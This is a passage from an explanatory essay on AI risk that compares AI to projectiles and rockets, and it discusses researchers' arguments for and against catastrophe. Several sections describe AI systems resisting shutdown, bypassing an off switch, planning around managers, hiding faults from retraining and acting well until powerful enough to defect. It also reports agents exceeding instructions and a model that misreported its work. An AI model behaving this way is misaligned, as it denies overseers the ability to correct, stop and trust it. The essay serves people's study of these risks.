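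Finally, a planner is harder to block than a projectile. A wall stops a shell. A torpedo returns to its course after a push, but a net across the harbour stops it because its steering rule doesn't include going round nets. A planner compares routes and can take the second best if the best is blocked. If the best is worth 10 to it and the second best 9, it loses only 1. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, for which a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

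Omohundro described how a system might defeat programmers who want to keep it from rewriting itself. If they put barriers around its code, it treats them as problems to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it may build a second program that does the forbidden computation. Omohundro thought it hopeless to block such routes one at a time.

A pursuer can still run out of routes. In chess, good players regularly force checkmate, a position in which every move fails, on opponents who are trying hard to avoid it. If uncontrolled AI is a pursuer rather than a shell, people would be in a contest with it, but they would not necessarily lose. The outcome would depend on how well each side plays and on what each is able to do.

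### A test for telling pursuers from projectiles

Seeing where a shell lands is not enough to tell whether it was pursuing its target. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test, defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

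Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left. The mouse ends up on the side it aims for 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will aim left in order to end up on the right.

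The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is pursuing. Suppose cheese now arrives at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter doesn't need a theory of what mice feel, but the mouse must have a chance to learn about each change.

Like the rock, the shell from the range formula fails the test. If gravity were half as strong, the shell would fly twice as far and miss, and nothing in it would compensate. The gun crew passes because, if they knew gravity was weaker, they would lower the barrel from 45 degrees to 15 and hit the same spot.

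The homing torpedo is a harder case because it responds when the target moves, which is why the 1943 classification counted it as purposeful. But suppose somebody crosses the wires to its rudder. A torpedo that used to remove half of its error at each step now adds half, so an error of 8 m grows to 12, 18 and 27 m. The torpedo never tries turning the other way, so by itself it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. They add that its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent, and the same is true of the torpedo and the process that created it.

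A chess program that searches ahead passes the test, but it is an agent only on the board. If bishops start to move like rooks and someone enters the new rule, the program chooses different moves at once, though it may judge positions worse than before. But if a spectator starts unplugging it whenever it gives check, it will keep giving check, because it has no way to represent plugs, and in that respect it is no more an agent than the rock.

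Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts depend partly on how one describes the system. If the rules of chess count as an input, the program always turns inputs into moves in the same way, so it looks more like the torpedo.

Today's AI models have weights that stay fixed after training. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues wrote that a trained policy is generally not an agent on its own by this test, because adapting it to a change would take retraining. This is less true of an AI agent that reads error messages as it works, because it can adapt to changes it discovers during the task. For example, if a familiar command starts deleting files and the agent learns this from an error message, it can switch to another command without retraining.

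Including the training process in the analysis also reveals pursuit that nobody planned. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise predicted clicks. If the predictions are based on how people reacted to earlier recommendations, a change in how content shifts people's opinions would change what the system recommends. The system would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although its designers asked only for clicks.

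### Goals that serve other goals

An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with other goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it were powerful enough, it would resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood a one-sentence version of the argument, whereas people in his audiences had angrily objected.

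Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a useful intermediate goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one.

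Even a modest goal can generate such behaviour. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check and recheck its count. Each check would make success slightly more certain, which would be reason enough to continue if checking had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom also describes exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. One that lacked easy ways to acquire resources, or that had equally powerful rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile.

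The mathematical versions of the argument work roughly by counting. Suppose an agent can bring about any of ten outcomes while it is running, and being switched off is an eleventh. If its goal ranks the eleven at random, being switched off comes first only one time in eleven, so staying on is better under ten out of eleven goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, according to which power-seeking tends to be optimal for a wide range of objectives.

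Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks how much such results tell us about the danger from real AI. One gap is that training does not pick goals at random. Developers can reward a system for stopping when told to, so the count in the example with eleven outcomes is a poor guide to what they end up with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. In the paperclip case, the agent never stops checking if any increase in the probability of success counts, but an agent that settles for 99% certainty stops almost immediately.

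*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, criticizes Omohundro's chess example. It argues that a chess program searches only through chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would not make it start guarding its plug. This is right, and it agrees with the causal test. The post accepts that a program whose search extended to the wider world might well find Omohundro's tactics, but says that assuming such a program begs the question. That was a reasonable answer in 2018, but developers have since built agents that use web browsers and programming environments, so the wider search space is no longer just an assumption.

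Carlsmith's version avoids the problem by restricting the argument to systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Their models also represent reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. A chess program has only the second property, and only within the game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that the theoretical case for power-seeking in capable, goal-directed systems was fairly strong but the evidence from real systems was weak, though researchers have run many more tests since.

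### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means the system's own success in bringing about a particular outcome. In the rocket comparison, people lacked the ability to steer, but here the AI itself steers, and the worry is which outcome it steers toward.

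The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why the two differ. Predictions can be checked against reality. Suppose that it rains on 80% of days and that each forecast is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecast of 80% averages −0.50, while an overconfident 99% averages −0.93. Training on such scores therefore pushes every forecaster towards the same answer. Destinations have no corresponding score, and by the orthogonality thesis equally capable systems may have quite different ones. A developer who adds data and computing power can expect only the predictions to improve.

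The supplement's example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that checkmates its human opponent whatever they try. The supplement also appeals to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that, roughly, anything that pursues outcomes efficiently behaves as if it had beliefs and a scale of how much it values each outcome. The theorem alone does not distinguish a pursuer from a projectile, because one could say that a shell places the highest value on following its actual path, which would make it perfectly efficient. The causal test excludes this reading, because the shell would not adapt if its path led somewhere else. Carlsmith's argument does not rely on such scales of value and requires only that the systems plan.

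### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether a pursuer with reason to protect itself would always resist being switched off. A robot can act at once, bypassing human control, or switch itself off. It can also announce its plan and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

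Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who judges perfectly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human's decision carries information. If the human presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and the robot does better by its own standard by not taking it. A random power cut has no such benefit. If the robot's announcement led to a coin toss instead of a human decision, waiting would be worth −1, less than switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action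 is good or bad.

If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting gives 9 on average and acting gives 10, so the robot bypasses the switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Alarmingly, a robot that is certain but mistaken would bypass the switch for the same reason.

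Between these cases there is a threshold. Let q be the probability that the robot gives to the action being good, and let the human err one time in ten in either direction. Then

acting = 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

waiting = 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 20(1 − q) = 11q − 2

Waiting is better than acting as long as q is below 18/19 (about 95%), so a robot that is 90% sure still asks first, while one that is 99% sure acts without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where a robot dealing with a human who is not fully rational leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

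Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between too much certainty, which weakens the robot's reason to defer, and too much uncertainty, which makes it inefficient. But the incentive to resist can be small. The certain robot gains only 1 point by bypassing the switch, so it would wait if the effort or risk of disabling the switch lost it 2 points.

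The model assumes that there is only one decision, that asking carries no penalty, and that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is best. It also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this last assumption. In its example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. Each combination is equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

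If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Even an assistant that shares the human's goal and works with a perfectly rational human therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the switch. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the best assistant defer less.

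The comparison with projectiles depends most on the assumption that the robot is trying to serve the human. The clinic scheduler whose score counts only treatment hours is not trying to do that. If a manager stops it at the even split, it scores 50 when it could have reached 100. The manager's objection gives it no reason to treat 100 as worse than 50, because its score doesn't depend on what the manager thinks. It would therefore have a reason to plan around the manager if it could. The game shows that resistance does not follow from intelligence alone. It also shows how a pursuer could be safer than a shell, which will not turn aside when someone realises that it is heading for the wrong target. But the pursuer would be safer only if developers gave it the right kind of uncertainty about the right goal.

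### Capable without lasting goals

Perhaps AI could become far more capable without having any goal that outlasts the current question. Such a system would have little reason to resist being switched off. For example, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and pursues no goal, and a chatbot can solve a hard physics problem and then stop.

MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep going wrong, and finishing one takes both skill at overcoming obstacles and a disposition to keep trying. Writing in 2025, MIRI observed that ChatGPT did not seem very goal-oriented and was also bad at long tasks, and suggested that the two were connected. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so people can now check whether they have become correspondingly harder to stop.

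The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a system that only makes predictions needs to steer if it is to predict very well. To predict the physical world, for example, a scientist has to design experiments and change the plan if they turn out to need stronger magnets. This argument applies to a system that has to gather its own evidence, but less clearly to one that learns from data people have already collected.

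Both replies show that hard tasks require persistence, but not that an AI must persist after the task ends or against the people in charge. Stockfish tries to win every game but does nothing to arrange the next one. An agent that spends a week repairing a program must get past many failed tests, yet it need not resist when the user cancels the job. Cancellation is an obstacle to the goal "get this program repaired", but not to the goal "do what the user currently wants". MIRI answers that developers cannot reliably choose between two such goals, because they shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing its goals directly. A model that has learned to get round obstacles might then try to get round its users too. Neither the off-switch game nor the convergence thesis can establish this, because it is a claim about what training produces.

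Even if someone builds a very capable system that only answers questions, other people can easily turn it into one that pursues goals. A short program can give a chatbot a goal, prompt it for the next step, carry out that step, report the result and prompt it again. This loop pursues the goal for as long as it runs, even though no single answer involves a lasting goal. Companies have good reason to build such loops, since customers will pay more for a finished job than for advice on how to do it.

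## The view that AI is corrected many times, not launched once

A gun crew cannot correct a shell in the air, but developers can correct an AI model from the start of its training until they withdraw it. Developers adjust the model's parameters in an enormous number of small steps, test it, release it to a few people before everyone else, watch what goes wrong and train the next version differently. People who think that comparisons with projectiles overstate the danger mainly argue that if the first attempt is poor, somebody will notice and correct it.

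### Most directions miss the Moon

One argument for pessimism is that only a tiny share of the goals a powerful AI system could have would be good for people, so the system will probably end up with a bad one. The philosopher William MacAskill rejected this reasoning in 2025, in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that most directions in which he can fire a gun miss the target, but that this "doesn't tell you much" about his chance of hitting it when he aims. Joe Rogero quotes and answers the remark in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct* (2025).

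The Moon makes a good target for checking MacAskill's point. Seen from the Earth, its disc has a radius of about 0.26 degrees, so the share of all directions that it fills is

(1 − cos 0.26°) / 2

or about 1 in 200,000. Somebody who fires at random will almost certainly miss. Suppose instead that a gunner aims at the centre of the disc and that the shots fly straight. The vertical and sideways errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ degrees. The chance of a hit is then

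P = 1 − exp(−0.26² / 2σ²)

| Typical aiming error σ | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.03% |
| 1 degree | 3% |
| 0.5 degrees | 13% |
| 0.2 degrees | 57% |
| 0.1 degrees | 97% |

The share of directions that miss is the same in every row, yet the chance of a hit runs from almost nothing to near certainty. MacAskill is right that the number of bad directions is little guide to whether someone who is aiming will miss. This doesn't mean AI developers will hit, since we can't tell from the formula which row applies to them. MacAskill has put the risk at 1% to 10%, depending on what is included, and calls the risk of an AI takeover enormously important.

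Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly criticizes people who treat building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In the formula, these choices change σ.

Only the ratio of the target's radius to σ matters, so a target half as wide requires twice the accuracy. Rogero accepts this framing and says that we need to know how hard the target is and how much aiming power the shooter has. He thinks that alignment is like shooting at the Moon with a musket, and that training on human writing upgrades the musket to a rocket launcher. But a musket ball leaves the barrel at a few hundred metres per second and would need about 11 km/s to reach the Moon, so it falls short however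 well the shooter aims. The musket therefore illustrates Rogero's belief that present methods cannot reach the target at all, but is not a reason to accept it.

### Correction during training

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, gave some reasons for the opposite belief when he went through Yudkowsky's Bankless interview claim by claim. Yudkowsky had argued that training an AI system for one thing might produce a system that wants another. His example was that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting ice cream, which did not exist while they were evolving.

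Pope replied that developers have controls that evolution lacked. Evolution acted on genes, which set up how a brain learns, and could not directly change what a particular person had learned. Pope compared this to trying to land a plane at a chosen airport by only altering the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. Training acts directly on the numbers that store what a model has learned, which is more like steering the plane in flight. People come to like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain, and a developer who doesn't want a model to acquire some taste can avoid rewarding the behavior that leads to it. Pope admitted that this is not easy, because the scoring rule is often itself a trained model, and nobody knows exactly what it rewards.

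Pope also objected to the rocket comparison. Yudkowsky had said that if you build a rocket for the first time and have got something wrong, you should be surprised if the mistake makes it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope answered that Yudkowsky is like a bystander who predicts that the rocket will fail, not the engineer who builds it, and that if the bystander has misunderstood rockets, the rocket is more likely to succeed. Both remarks can be right, because Yudkowsky was describing unknown errors in a design, which usually make the design worse, while Pope was describing unknown errors in an argument for failure, which usually make failure less likely. Anyone who compares AI to a rocket should therefore specify whether they mean the builder's errors or the forecaster's.

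Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. They called AI systems "white boxes", because developers can read every number inside a model and calculate how a small change to any of them would affect the score. Parents and dog trainers can't do this with the brain of a child or a dog. Belrose and Pope argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill its makers, training would tend to remove the plan and reuse that part of the model for something that improved the score.

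Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, denied this last step. A system that wants something quite different from what its makers want, and understands that it is in training, also has reason to score well. If two versions of a model both score 90, one honest and one biding its time, training favors neither, because it compares only scores. If the secret plan uses capacity that could have raised the score to 91, training pushes against the plan, as Belrose and Pope expected. Their argument therefore works only for bad goals that lower the score during training. Being able to read a model's numbers might help to find the other bad goals, but *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out a huge gap between having those numbers and understanding what is going on in them.

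### Failures that people survive

Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, so that the process could continue to very high levels of capability. MacAskill similarly describes people first aligning a system somewhat weaker than themselves, then using it to align a slightly stronger one.

If each handover succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that n handovers all succeed is pⁿ. At 99% each, the chance for 20 handovers is about 82%. For the whole chain to be 99% safe, each handover has to be about 99.95% safe. That is a severe standard, but it applies only if a failed handover ends the process. If people can notice the failure, switch the system off and try again, each attempt can be much less reliable. A method that works only half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

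So repetition helps people only if they notice and survive their failures, and otherwise works against them. The number of corrections developers make cannot settle the argument, because most corrections fix failures that were never going to be fatal.

Samin's main objection is that weak systems' ability to supervise other weak systems, which he had expected, is little evidence that they could supervise one far more capable than any person. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes's reply to the same essay, gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the technical problem being hard. Even if someone finds an easy method of control, competing developers may not all use it. MacAskill's analogy has one gunner taking careful aim, but many developers are building AI, and some are in a hurry.

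### Correction in use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from training to use. They argue that a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a paperclip factory.

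Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the companies' safety records contributed to these results. Their counterexample is social media, where neither customers nor regulators corrected the companies quickly. These companies use AI to choose what people see, and critics blame this for many social ills, but it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular feed. Feedback requires somebody to measure the error, and a car crash is much easier to measure than damage to public debate.

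A system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. They expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. They also want defences outside the model, such as better computer security, which would work however the model behaved. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes their claim that control can make AI safe enough without alignment.

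Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. So at least one leading company gave agents more access than they had shown they could handle. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

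Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and explain the term using the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on a collision course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Research might similarly show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. But the asteroid's path did not depend on what the astronomers did next, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor themselves insist that the behaviour of future AI systems depends on what developers and regulators do, so measuring today's models more carefully cannot settle how models that nobody has designed yet will behave.

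### Machines too fast to interrupt

Wiener, whose anti-aircraft work led to the 1943 classification, explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) why being able to correct a machine might not be enough. He accepted that people can eventually understand any machine they make, but they may understand it long after it has finished what they set it to do. Similarly, a driver can see a wall, brake correctly and still hit it. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene and its actions cannot be undone, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

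Wiener gave the example of a machine that plans wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water. The apprentice notices the mistake in plenty of time but doesn't know how to stop the broom, and he is about to drown when his master comes back.

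At 30 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 m before the car begins to slow. Likewise, an agent that acts every two seconds completes 1,800 actions between hourly checks. Making the agent ten times faster raises the number to 18,000 unless people check more often. People's control therefore depends on their speed relative to the machine's, and a faster AI system becomes more like a projectile even if its off switch works just as well.

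People can choose to make a fast machine wait. A developer can require an agent to get approval before it deletes files or spends money, however quickly it does everything else. Waiting makes the agent less useful, so companies have a reason to reduce it as they come to trust their agents. Whether they reduce it too early depends on their judgement and on competition. How closely a machine resembles Wiener's shell-like machine therefore depends partly on how people decide to use it.

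### Steering that comes too late

Rogero applies a version of Wiener's worry to AI development as a whole. He agrees that it is useful to launch small test rockets, add thrusters and a radio, and watch what happens. But a rocket launched straight at the Moon misses, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and Rogero adds that it doesn't carry enough fuel to correct its course on the way. He also argues that practice in the atmosphere doesn't prepare anyone for space, which in his analogy begins when an AI system is clever enough that it could probably kill everyone. The rules are different there even if the rocket passes into space smoothly.

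Real Moon flights support his point about fuel. The engine burn that sent Apollo 11 out of Earth orbit added about 3 km/s to its speed, and it was accurate enough that the crew made only one correction on the way out, of about 6 m/s.

A late correction also needs more fuel than an early one. Ignoring gravity, a rocket that is going to miss by a distance m, with time t left, has to change its sideways speed by

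Δv = m / t

With three days to go, a push of 26 m/s corrects the 6,700 km miss that results from a one-degree error. With an hour to go, the same correction takes nearly 1,900 m/s, more than half of what it took to leave Earth orbit. The rocket can in principle be steered the whole way, but at some point the correction requires more fuel than it has left.

For AI, Rogero puts that point at the moment when AI systems do basically all AI research themselves. Companies are deliberately trying to start this process, known as recursive self-improvement, with systems they have not yet aligned. Rogero expects it to go wrong. He doubts that monitoring the systems will help, because he thinks researchers do not understand them well enough to interpret what they see and have no tools precise enough to correct errors that build on one another. He grants that people could learn a lot by studying misaligned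 systems, but thinks they should do this before starting the process. An institution fit for the job would map the whole route and design even its emergency procedures before launch.

He is pessimistic mainly because AI has no counterpart to orbital mechanics and nobody can say precisely where the target is. He is 95% confident that people need to do most or all alignment work before AI takes over most or all AI research. He says evidence that AI agents are good at auditing other AI systems might count against his view, because people may then be able to correct the course even during recursive self-improvement.

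MacAskill asked why anyone should be confident that all the work people might do, including work done with AI assistance and in time gained through other precautions, will fall short. Rogero's essay explains how it could fall short but doesn't justify near certainty, because the fuel in the comparison corresponds to nothing that has been measured in AI. Correcting AI might become harder over time because systems have spread, because people have come to depend on them, or because the systems resist. It might also become easier, since better AI helps find faults. Rogero notes that failed rocket launches are expensive but don't end the world, so the point of no return is his addition to the comparison. He thinks most researchers who hope to align AI by ordinary methods would agree that such a point exists.

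### A probe that had to work the first time

Engineers sometimes build things that have to work on the first attempt. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes asks whether AI developers could copy them. He worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor for heat, vibration and radiation on the ground, but not in the Sun's atmosphere, where it still worked perfectly.

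Byrnes says such teams know exactly what the device has to do and in what conditions, and have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. In tests they record many measurements and compare them with the model's predictions, because a device can pass a test for the wrong reason. A surprising measurement is a sign that they have overlooked something, even if the device has not failed.

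AI developers cannot do this at present. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report a quantity and how large its error may be. Nobody can write a specification like that for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, because it would be valuable for doing things that nobody had thought of. Yet Byrnes thinks that it will need to be as reliable as the probe, because there will be "no do-overs" the first time such systems spread around the world and have a chance to entrench their own power.

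The gap between safe tests and that first occasion is a distribution shift. Suppose a system passes all 3,000 of a developer's tests. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But, as with MIRI's two barrels of balls, even many more passes would not rule out a high failure rate in the kinds of situations the tests left out.

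People who expect AI to improve gradually see less of a problem, because each system will be only a little different from the one before. Byrnes answers with the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on would not help, because the first test to reveal the danger would set the atmosphere on fire. This is true if the testers learn only whether the atmosphere caught fire. If they could measure how close each explosion came to starting a self-sustaining fire, the small tests would be very informative. Whether gradual progress makes AI safer therefore depends on whether developers can measure something that gets worse before a catastrophe happens. Deception in tests might be such a measure, unless systems also get better at hiding it.

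Readers of Byrnes's essay raised several objections. One suggested concentrating on narrow tasks, such as making a language model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but nearly useless at speed in cold rain. Another observed that AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and that many people trust trends they can see more than abstract arguments that the future will be different. A third recommended methods from industrial safety, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible. Byrnes's essay had already addressed a simple version of this, a list of prohibitions. Like Omohundro, he expects a clever system to get round such a list, and he adds that nobody knows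 how to make the system reliably obey its spirit.

One objection is that nobody will rely on a single AI system. A data centre would run many, and engineers know how to build dependable systems from undependable parts. If each of three systems independently approves a harmful plan 1% of the time, and the plan needs two approvals, it gets through about 0.03% of the time. But if the three are copies of one model and share its flaw, they will all approve the plan together, and the figure stays at 1%. Three rockets built from the same faulty drawings have the same problem. Redundancy therefore helps most when developers use systems that fail in different ways.

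### Which moment is the launch?

A rocket has an obvious moment of launch, but several events could count as the launch of an AI model. These events differ in what people can still do afterwards.

| Possible launch | What people can still do | What they cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| The end of training | Test the model, retrain it or delete it | Nothing, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Use inside the company | Restrict the model or switch it off | What it has already done, such as code it wrote or data it sent out |
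| Public release on the company's servers | Change the model or withdraw it | Harm to users, and whatever people have learned from it |
| Publication of the weights | Release a safer model later | Every copy that people have downloaded |
| AI doing nearly all AI research | Stop the process, if they notice in time and still can | Flaws that earlier systems have passed on unnoticed |

Releasing a model to the public is not much like launching a projectile if the model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it in an afternoon. Public release gets the most attention, but use inside the company can matter more, since an agent working there may have access to the computers that hold the model and the programs that train its successor. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a model, comes closest to firing a shell, because nobody can recall the copies.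 Even then, the model becomes more capable only if people train it further or connect it to better tools. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, except that the developer didn't choose it.

AI research by AI differs from firing a shell because an AI could build its successor, and because the process has no clear starting moment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI models to write data-filtering code and speed up the mathematics on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without people intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. If people lose the ability to correct AI in this way, they may lose it gradually, with no single moment that counts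 as a launch.

### Destruct commands and withdrawn models

If a large rocket strays towards a populated area, a safety officer or an automatic system on board can usually, as a last resort, cut its engines or set off explosives that break it up. This limits the damage from a miss but doesn't help the rocket reach its target. It has to happen while the debris will still fall somewhere empty, and it can go wrong. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the charges went off as intended, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds more.

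Withdrawing an AI model resembles a destruct command but is in some ways better, because a company can stop a model without destroying it, study what went wrong and restore the previous version. Retraining changes a model's aims without discarding the model, which has no equivalent for a rocket in flight. Narayanan and Kapoor also list automatic protections, including circuit breakers, which stop a system when some measurement passes a limit, and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, such as following a fixed rule. They recommend giving a system only the access it needs and making its actions reversible where possible.

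The rocket's designers have some advantages too. They can keep the destruct system separate from the guidance system, so a fault in one need not disable the other. They also have only one rocket to stop, and it doesn't resist. By contrast, retraining an AI system can teach it to hide a fault instead of removing the fault. Stopping the system also does harm if a hospital or a power company depends on it, which gives people a reason to hesitate. A circuit breaker responds only to the quantities its designers thought to measure.

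OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a correction before launch. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

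The tests found a fault and the company gave up a product because of it, which is what people who believe in repeated correction would hope to see. The case also supports the steering view's claim that capability can carry errors further, because the model had become more persistent at its tasks and also worse at staying within its instructions. The tests could catch this because the model showed the behaviour during testing.

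### Slowing down in order to steer

If each correction takes a fixed time, a slower vehicle can receive more corrections over the same distance. Suppose that finding and fixing a fault in a model takes a month. If AI capability doubles every six months, developers can make six rounds of fixes per doubling. If it doubles every two months, they can make only two. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first essay on the subject, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In his second essay, Amodei writes that at this stage it is necessary both to steer in the right direction and to "slow down enough" to navigate safely.

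Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this waiting period is an experiment and that the company has also paused some launches. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

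Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
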